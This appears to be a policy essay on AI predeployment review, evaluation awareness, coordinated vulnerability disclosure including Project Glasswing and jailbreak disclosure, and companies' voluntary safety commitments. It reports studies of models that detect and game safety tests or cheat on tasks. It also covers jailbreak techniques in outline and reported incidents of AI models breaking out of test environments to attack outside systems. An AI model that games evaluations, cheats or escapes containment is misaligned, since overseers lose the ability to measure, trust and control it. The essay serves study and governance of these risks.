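All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, an assumption that is getting weaker. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being evaluated and did not always put it into words. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, the company's analysis of the model's internal activity linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect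 of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour. The complaint is justified, since readers need to know whether the test results are too favourable or too harsh.

Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

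A model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on a task fell from 34% to 7% when a line in the instructions said the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice called the findings very tentative.

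In contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found that all six models it examined handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in similar real work. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one, and correct and false explanations had opposite effects. The models seem to respond to what they think the tester wants, and they often guess wrong. Reviewers therefore cannot correct for the gap by lowering every score by a fixed amount.

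Reviewers also can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six open-weight models to distinguish test prompts from real conversations, imperfectly but clearly better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed a test. Some of the internal signal may reflect the format of the prompts, because a school mathematics problem doesn't look much like ordinary conversation.

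Researchers have not settled whether awareness of being tested changes how models respond to misuse. Heidari and colleagues describe the evidence on behaviour as mixed. Aranguri and Bloom found that awareness of a test made the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found only limited effects across several open-weight models. At least one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often included references to being tested.

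Test awareness is a serious problem for measuring known dangers, but it explains less than the other causes do about why reviews miss new kinds of misuse. A model that behaved the same in testing and deployment could still pass a review that did not test for the harm in question.

### Early control and late knowledge

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge of the University of Aston described a problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

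Predeployment review happens while the company can still delay a model, retrain it or restrict who gets it, but has seen almost nothing of how the public will use it. After release, the company can learn from its logs, from outside researchers and from victims. By then customers have built products on the model, and withdrawing it would hurt them as well as the company.

The dilemma is less severe for a model that runs on the company's own computers than for the technologies Collingridge had in mind. The company can add a filter or close an account on the day it discovers a misuse. But it has to discover the misuse first, and Anthropic took months to discover a break-in by one of its own models. The developer of an open-weight model may learn just as much after release but can do little about it.

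Releasing a model to a few trusted partners first lets the company watch some real use while it still has control. The partners will find flaws in the model and in their own systems. But the company has chosen them because they are unlikely to misuse the model, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a criminal would try.

### Is imagined misuse a real danger?

Some scientists think such worries have run far ahead of the evidence. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) responded to the drug-discovery experiment by calling AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", given how many chemical weapons already exist. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what is possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought regulation could be premature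 until someone showed that the software made weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development.

The sceptics are right that the experiment did not show how much the software would help someone make a weapon. It produced a list of predictions, and the scientists chose not to test any of them. But it is good evidence that competent people can overlook a harmful use of their own tool, and would still be even if every new molecule on the list turned out to be useless.

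Walsh and Gronvall (2025) make a broader version of the objection in *Virologist Opinions*, which analyses 20 interviews from mid-2024, 19 of them with academic virologists. They argue that judging risk only by theoretical potential may overestimate how likely misuse is, and that evidence about how models perform and how people use them would be a better guide. Most interviewees wanted laboratory results before they would believe that an AI tool could design a new pathogen. Some asked why AI would be better than nature at making pathogens more dangerous, or why an attacker would use AI when biology already offers deadly options.

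These opinions are informed, but they come from a small group at an early date. Walsh and Gronvall approached 84 people, and 54 never replied. Most interviewees were unfamiliar with how evaluators test models. Many also expected their views to change, and the interviews took place more than two years before GPT-6.2 Astra far outscored experts on virology questions. That score removes one reason to doubt that models know enough to be useful, but it does not refute the interviewees, who were asking for laboratory results.

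Their argument is a good reason not to restrict research because of a frightening scenario alone, but it is a weaker defence of predeployment review. If only laboratory work can show that a model is dangerous, reviewers cannot show that it is safe by asking it questions. Evidence about how people use a model arrives only after release, when it is hardest to act on, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. The argument also depends on the difficult physical work needed to turn a biological idea into a weapon, which hacking does not require.

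### Testing abilities instead of scenarios

A more promising response is to test for broad abilities rather than for particular pathogens or plots, as Pannu and colleagues recommend. They cite a US National Academies panel that considered it futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology. Lists of pathogens make rules easy to follow, but they go out of date and can create a false sense of security. If evaluators test whether a model could help make pathogens in general more dangerous, the results also apply to pathogens that nobody thought to list.

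Broad tests work well where many harms depend on the same difficult skill. The Zero Energy results, for example, matter whether the attacker wants money, secrets or sabotage, so reviewers do not have to foresee the motive or the victim. The gravest harms usually require rare skills, so broad tests are probably the best protection review can offer against those that reviewers fail to foresee.

Capability tests still depend on someone choosing which abilities to test. Pannu and colleagues take theirs from earlier lists of risky research and would start with those that could lead to a pandemic. That is sensible when time is limited, but it leaves lesser harms for later. A high score also does not determine which requests a model should refuse, because security teams and attackers both need to find software flaws. The drug-discovery company knew what its software could do and still overlooked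 how it could be misused.

Some misuse requires no dangerous ability. The fake job applicants needed a model that could write a good cover letter, and no reviewer would hold back a model because it could write one.

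## How does coordinated disclosure work, and when does it fail?

When predeployment review misses a danger, someone outside the company may still discover it before it does much harm. That person then has to decide whom to tell. A public announcement warns potential victims but also informs potential attackers. Security researchers have argued over this choice for decades, and their usual compromise is coordinated disclosure.

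### From finder to published fix

*An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2026) divides work on a software flaw into detection, assessment, repair and disclosure. The finder confirms the flaw is real and reports it privately to the vendor, which may be a large company or a few volunteers who maintain a free program. The vendor reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is, then writes and releases a patch. Users install the patch, some of them months late. The finder then publishes the details, often with an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws.

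The embargo needs a deadline because a vendor may put off fixing a flaw that nobody else knows about. By convention, finders publish after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the vendor releases one sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic follows this rule for the flaws its models find. If a vendor doesn't respond within 30 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. If attackers are already using the flaw, it allows only seven days. Apart from some legal reporting duties, nothing forces either side to take part.

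Some researchers prefer full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw at once so that vendors have to act. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, note that vendors and emergency response teams prefer coordination. Advocates of full disclosure have a point, since a hospital can't disconnect a machine it doesn't know is flawed. Coordinated disclosure with a deadline for publication gives them part of what they want.

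Coordinated disclosure depends on four conditions:

- **An identifiable owner.** Somebody has authority over the faulty product and will answer the report.
- **A possible repair.** The owner can remove the flaw, or at least stop people from exploiting it.
- **A repair faster than rediscovery.** Users are protected before somebody else finds the same flaw.
- **A trustworthy recipient.** Nobody who receives the report leaks it or uses it for an attack, as a government that collects flaws might.

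The flaw Dan Kaminsky found in the domain name system barely met all four conditions in 2008. Other researchers worked out its details about two weeks after suppliers released their fixes, well before he had planned to explain it.

Even inside a single company, it can be unclear who is responsible. Kholoosi and colleagues reviewed 57 studies of people who do this work and found that this uncertainty was among the most persistent problems, along with a shortage of time and security expertise.

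Flaws are easiest to fix before anyone depends on the product. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, was still a candidate for an American standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic published an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers usually measure key strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the number of bits cuts that work by far more than half. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack with one researcher in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000.

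HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). They could do so because nobody had deployed it. If banks and browsers had already adopted HAWK, each would have had to change its own products.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic placed an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, under embargo. It considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from general release but gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) announced this as Project Glasswing on 7 April, with launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

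In May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that competitors would catch up within 6 to 12 months. Project Glasswing therefore gave defenders a head start whose length Anthropic could not control. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out that no regulator could have required the embargo.

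Within about a month, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. Mozilla's figure is the most useful of these because it covers flaws that were fixed. On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

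The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details. But any embargo requires a finder to withhold details, so the secrecy alone doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated, although it did mean that outsiders had to take much of the project on trust.

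Anthropic publishes a code computed from the details of each open-source flaw that it has reported or plans to report. When the details become public, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches the published one. A match shows that Anthropic has not changed the finding since it published the code, but it does not show that the flaw was real or serious.

### The reported break-in

The embargo on the model may have failed on its first day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. A source cited by SiliconANGLE (2026) said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

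David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have got in. That is a guess, since access by a group that included a contractor is little evidence of what a foreign intelligence service has done. His first point is stronger, because each new partner that adds defenders also adds people who might let somebody else in.

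A leak of this kind can also be more damaging than a leaked bug report, because access to the model could help someone find hundreds of flaws rather than the one a report exposes. But Anthropic can close the account once it discovers the intruder, and there is no equivalent way to contain a leaked report.

### How many flaws have vendors repaired?

There is no complete count, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without adding those fixes to Anthropic's public tally (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). The public figures cover only the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. The May figures below come from Anthropic and from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

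| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

The proportion of reported flaws with a known patch rose from about 6% to about 12%. This comparison is rough because Anthropic stopped counting many duplicates between the two counts, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Some of the 5,087 reported flaws may not be real, since 3,225 went to maintainers without a check by an outside firm. A patch protects only the users who install it.

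VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a much lower figure of 217 repairs, with only 15 new ones since September, while Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings. According to Cornelißen, the figures differ because the 217 are entries marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list, whereas the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The larger number is therefore the better measure of repair.

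Anthropic uses "duplicate" on that list for a flaw that it had itself recorded twice, but VulnCheck also interpreted the list's 1,670 or so duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws first. VulnCheck's criticism of the pace was better supported, although the company sells data about software flaws and had a commercial reason to be severe. Even on the more generous measure, almost nine in ten reported flaws had no known patch.

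It found evidence that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and doubted that the danger was as great as Anthropic had suggested. The low number is weak evidence against the project, because attackers would also make little use of these flaws if the embargo had worked and users had installed the patches in time.

The delay begins with checking whether possible flaws are real. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. In October, Anthropic started a free scanning service that sends findings straight to projects that sign up (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Maintainers get these reports sooner, but have to work out for themselves which are real.

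VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low in severity and had not yet assessed the other nine. On 26 October curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because it was receiving so many reports from all sources. Finders now have to post such flaws publicly, with no embargo. That is probably sensible, because keeping a minor bug secret isn't worth hours of a volunteer's time.

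Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The project has helped to make some software safer, but it has been much better at finding flaws than at getting them fixed.

### A queue that misses its deadline

A simple calculation shows why hard work by vendors may not be enough. Suppose that finders report 5,000 flaws each month, and that vendors repair 1,500 a month in order of discovery. A flaw found *t* months after the start has 5,000*t* flaws ahead of it. Vendors finish those 5,000*t*/1,500 months after the start, so the new flaw has to wait

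5,000*t*/1,500 − *t* ≈ 2.33*t* months.

Every flaw found after roughly the first 39 days will wait more than 90 days for a repair and miss the deadline. After a year, 42,000 flaws are waiting, and the newest will wait 28 months. Doubling the repair rate to 3,000 a month only moves that cutoff to about four and a half months. To keep up indefinitely, vendors would have to repair flaws as fast as people find them.

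Vendors can do better by repairing the most dangerous flaws first. If fewer than 1,500 a month are dangerous, vendors can fix all of those by the deadline while trivial ones wait. But this requires reliable severity ratings, and ratings that put most flaws at the top give vendors little help in choosing what to fix first. VulnCheck cited an analysis, which Cornelißen repeated, in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

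The numbers in the example are invented, but the real gap looks wider. Between May and November, Anthropic's tally of reports grew by about 650 a month and its tally of known patches by about 100. These reports went to hundreds of projects with separate queues, so some maintainers may have been keeping up while others fell far behind. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But vendors had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, and quick repairs are finished first.

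Anthropic has responded by shortening the deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for flaws reported from 1 January 2027 (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Anthropic argues that the 90-day rule assumed two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently, and that AI has made this much more likely. It will agree on a different schedule when a flaw is unusually hard to repair, as can happen in critical infrastructure.

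In the example, flaws would start to miss a 30-day deadline after about 13 days. A shorter deadline might make vendors repair flaws faster, but otherwise it only changes when the public learns about an unrepaired flaw. Earlier publication helps if attackers have probably found the flaw already, because users can take precautions, but if they haven't, it reveals the flaw to them. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is increasing but doesn't give the rate, which outsiders would need to judge whether 30 days is right.

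Anthropic has also let the deadline slip. In June VulnCheck noticed ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were still overdue and gave the maintainers another 30 days. The extra time may well protect users, but a vendor that has seen deadlines pass without consequence has less reason to meet the next one.

### Flaws in the models themselves

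The flaws that Mythos found were in ordinary software, where a maintainer can correct the faulty code. Jailbreaks fit the four conditions less well.

The first difficulty is that a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so no single company owns the problem. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used open-weight models to generate strings of odd text that also got past the safeguards of commercial chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They told the companies before publishing. Kaminsky's flaw also affected several suppliers, but they could adopt a similar fix because their products followed a common technical standard. Each AI company trains its own models and builds its own filters, so one company's fix may not work for another.

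The finder therefore has to tell several competitors, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. The Frontier Model Forum gives its members a channel for sharing this information, but a developer outside it may first hear of a jailbreak when an attacker uses it.

Jailbreaks are also harder to repair than software flaws. A programmer can often remove a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, then test that the attack no longer works. A model has no equivalent lines to change, and although its developer can block a particular wording or train the model to refuse it, a different wording may still succeed. For example, the companies could block the strings that Zou and colleagues had found, but the same technique could produce new ones. Publishing the details of a jailbreak after a partial repair may therefore help attackers find a variation that still works.

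Coordinated disclosure is still worthwhile for jailbreaks, because a company can update a model on its own computers without waiting for customers to install a patch. But disclosure often leads to a quick improvement rather than a lasting fix.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot fix a flaw in their copies, so an embargo will not lead to a fix for them. Telling the developer privately is still useful if it has not yet released the weights, or if the flaw would carry over into its next model.

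Others may be able to use that time to repair whatever the model could attack, which may be the best protection when a model has a dangerous ability. Glasswing was based on this idea, and Anthropic's partners fixed their own software rather than Mythos. Companies that manufacture DNA offer a similar opportunity in biology.

### A repair in biology

Many DNA manufacturers use screening software to check whether an order resembles a dangerous gene. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a Microsoft-led study in *Science*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could make such genes harder to recognise. They used openly available software to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening tools. They worked entirely on computers and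 made none of the proteins.

The tools could not reliably detect the altered versions, and their performance varied widely. The researchers told the tools' developers privately and worked with them on fixes, which manufacturers received before the study was published. With the fixes, the tools detected an average of about 97% of the versions that the researchers considered most likely to keep their harmful function.

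About 3% of those still got through. Nobody knows how many of them would work, because the researchers relied on predictions instead of laboratory tests. The repair also doesn't help when a manufacturer doesn't screen its orders, and better design software could reopen the gap.

The researchers had to publish enough for other scientists to check the study without giving anyone instructions for misuse. They left the sensitive data out of the article and deposited it with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, which vets people who ask for it. Access is tiered, with stricter conditions for more hazardous material.

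This is probably the best example of coordinated disclosure for a danger created by AI. The screening tools had a few known developers who could change them, and the researchers kept the secret until the fixes were ready. They did not need to withdraw the design software, which was already public.

### An embargo on biological AI

In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) propose making this kind of preparation routine. They recommend an embargo when a developer or evaluator discovers a worrying biological ability in a model that is not yet widely available.

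The embargo would start when tests showed that a model could, for example, make a sensitive kind of laboratory work easier or get past a safeguard. The model's name and its developer's publicity would not trigger it. Evaluators would also consider what the model might learn from additional data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life, left viruses that infect human cells out of its training data, which made it worse at predictions about human viruses. A later user with the missing data might be able to restore some of that ability.

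When the embargo began, a written statement would name what triggered it, which evaluators were invited, what evidence was needed for release and who had authority to decide. The embargo would end when defenders had achieved something specific, such as completing an independent audit, updating DNA screening or testing a diagnostic method. Trump and colleagues consider the 30 days in the June executive order a poor measure of biological readiness because assessing a model's biological risks can take weeks or months.

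Conditions of this kind make more sense than a fixed period, since the passage of time alone doesn't make anything safer. But they could keep an embargo going indefinitely if the defensive work stalled, and another company might release a similar model in the meantime. The proposal also lets an embargo end with a public explanation of the remaining risk. A developer in a hurry could write one quickly, so the value of the scheme would depend heavily on who decides whether the explanation is good enough, and in a voluntary scheme the developer could choose that person.

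Trump and colleagues themselves raise the further objection that the developer and a small circle of partners could become private gatekeepers. Partners would get a powerful research tool before their competitors, and the public would have to trust their explanation of why everyone else must wait. Glasswing relied on organisations with large security teams and close ties to Anthropic. In biology, the relevant knowledge is spread more widely across hospitals, public health laboratories, DNA manufacturers and universities in many countries. A small circle would therefore miss people who could spot problems, as well as being unfair.

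OpenAI has already begun giving trusted developers and government partners access to its life-science models through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense. Trump and colleagues propose choosing participants by role and competence, including institutions outside the developer's home country, and publishing the conflict-of-interest rules and a summary of what changed during the embargo. They suggest starting with small pilots, including one on DNA screening.

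Cybersecurity has also moved towards wider access. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, when Glasswing had about 200 partners. In October it introduced three levels of access for vetted security professionals (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). But the Mythos break-in is a warning about how hard it is to control a model that thousands of people can use, and an outbreak would be far harder to reverse than a hacked account.

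Many defenders may not need the model. The developers of DNA screening software needed examples that their tools had missed, and could fix the tools without unrestricted access to an AI system. Under a biological embargo, a few evaluators from different institutions and countries could receive the model, and each of the many other defenders could receive only the findings it needs.

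## Do companies keep voluntary promises when rivals do not?

An embargo or a long predeployment review puts the company that observes it at a disadvantage, because a competitor can release a similar model in the meantime. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies would do better if both held back, but each has a reason not to.

### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B have each finished a frontier model, and each must choose whether to delay it for thorough testing or rush it out. The table uses invented numbers to show the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B.

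| | B delays | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B delays, A gets 3 by delaying and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by delaying and 2 by rushing. A therefore gains a point by rushing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had delayed. A promise to delay doesn't change these payoffs, so A would break it even if it fully trusted B to keep the same promise.

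Suppose a government imposes a fine worth 2 on any company that rushes. Rushing is then worth 4 − 2 = 2 against a rival that delays and 2 − 2 = 0 against one that rushes. Delaying is still worth 3 and 1, so it is the better choice in both cases. Any fine above 1 would have this effect if the company were certain to pay it. If inspections catch a rushed release with probability *q*, the expected fine is 2*q*, which exceeds 1 only when *q* is more than one half, so the fine deters rushing only if inspections catch more than half of rushed releases.

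If B is outside the law's reach, the fine does not deter it, and it still gains by rushing. A delays to avoid the fine and gets 1, while B gets 4. Without the fine, both would have rushed and A would have got 2, so A has a legitimate complaint about a rule that binds only A. The public may still be better off with one rushed model than with two, but the game's payoffs include only what the companies get.

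### What the game leaves out

Real companies release several models a year and can respond to what their rivals did last time. Suppose both companies delay until one rushes, and then both rush in every later round. The company that rushes first gains 1 immediately, then loses 1 in every later round because it gets 2 instead of 3. If the chance of another round is always *d*, the expected number of later rounds, and so the expected loss, is *d*/(1 − *d*). This loss is at least as large as the gain when *d* is at least one half, so companies that expect to keep competing can keep their promises without any fine.

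That result holds only if each company can see whether the other rushed and cares about later rounds. A company that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead has little reason to worry about later rounds. With many competitors, a single defector can also end the arrangement for everyone.

Reputation can take the place of a fine if customers, staff or investors punish recklessness. Caution may also win customers, which is roughly what Schneier suspected of Project Glasswing. Rushing can also hurt the company that does it, as OpenAI discovered when its models broke into Hugging Face. If the risk of an accident cut the value of rushing against a patient rival from 4 to 2.5, each company would prefer to delay if it was confident that the other would too. Companies in that position need reassurance more than punishment. The game does not determine whether real companies are in that position,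 so the evidence has to come from how they behave.

### Scores for the 2023 promises

The most detailed study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the commitments made at the Biden White House. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each case separately and agreed on about 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

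The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed last, got 13%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero in this area. The study gives the area's average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies scored at most two-thirds each, which puts the average below 21%.

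All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. This fits the game, in which companies do what benefits them, but it doesn't prove that companies behave this way, because some signatories hardly develop models of their own and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security.

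Wang and colleagues' 53% also measures disclosure rather than compliance. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish the evidence the study looked for. A company could guard its weights well and still score zero, or earn credit for publishing an excellent policy that it ignored.

OpenAI did not earn the point for having a programme to detect insider threats. In October 2026 it disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cited five people who said that staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. The device alone does not show that OpenAI lacked such a programme, but the staff concerns make it harder to attribute the missing point only to a lack of disclosure.

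Newer assessments are also unfavourable. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, had a panel of experts grade eight companies for the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, and none received better than a C+. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and rates voluntary commitments the weakest in design, although they govern the most capable models. One person made those ratings, and Rost offers the patterns in them as hypotheses.

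### Promises that depend on rivals

Two leading companies have safety frameworks that take competitors' actions into account. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

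Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train more dangerous models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. It dropped that promise in February 2026, according to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that if the company stopped on its own while competitors carried on, it would help nobody. The revised policy relies more on disclosure, including regular risk reports.

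The argument is reasonable, because a careful company that drops out of the race may leave it to careless ones. But acting on it weakens the promise when competition makes the promise most valuable. If every company reserves the right to follow the least careful one, a single release can loosen all their frameworks. Anthropic's change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments' promise to stop.

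### Warnings inside OpenAI

On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. In emails the newspaper saw, they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's reprint, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said OpenAI added no further protections. Outside researchers also said the company at first disregarded their reports of flaws in its systems.

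OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts immediately on flaws that outsiders report. He accepted that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some research, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the Times report.

Journalists read the messages, so the warning and the executives' answer are well supported. The claim that nothing changed afterwards relies on the employees' accounts. Better monitoring might not have prevented the escape, which used a previously unknown flaw, but it could have revealed the escape sooner. The executives' answer is the most important evidence about incentives because they gave a release date as their reason to continue.

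David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's risk framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases, made a similar complaint after resigning. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company had rushed from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary, according to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026). A researcher leaving Anthropic accused that company and its competitors of putting the AI race ahead of safety. People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff, but Robinson had been part of the process he criticised for more than three years.

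### Three dismissals

*OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 2 October that OpenAI had dismissed three other safety researchers. A week later, the company said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

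Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and said that he had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing. He said elsewhere that OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that senior people supported this work and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang said that she had already asked OpenAI to remove her access to an executive's inbox when she accidentally opened a sensitive email in it, and that she reported this within minutes.

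OpenAI has not explained publicly what each of the three dismissed employees did wrong, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and good motives would not excuse a serious breach. But the dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI was right about all three. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever account is right.

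### A speed-up of almost two

Anthropic and METR disagreed about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup but put it at less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a factor above two plausible. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

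Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold for accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and said it had not relied on observations of current ones.

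The problem is false precision more than hidden danger, because an estimate of 1.97 is not meaningfully different from 2 when the uncertainty is so large. Anthropic should still have told the public what it told METR. METR (2026) had already found the company's published evidence inadequate when it reviewed the February report, although it agreed that the risk was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing response in a staff survey as a negative answer.

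### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

Companies have also accepted delays that no law required. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now has no live internet connection, that its strongest models continually test the barriers around that training, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

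In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026).

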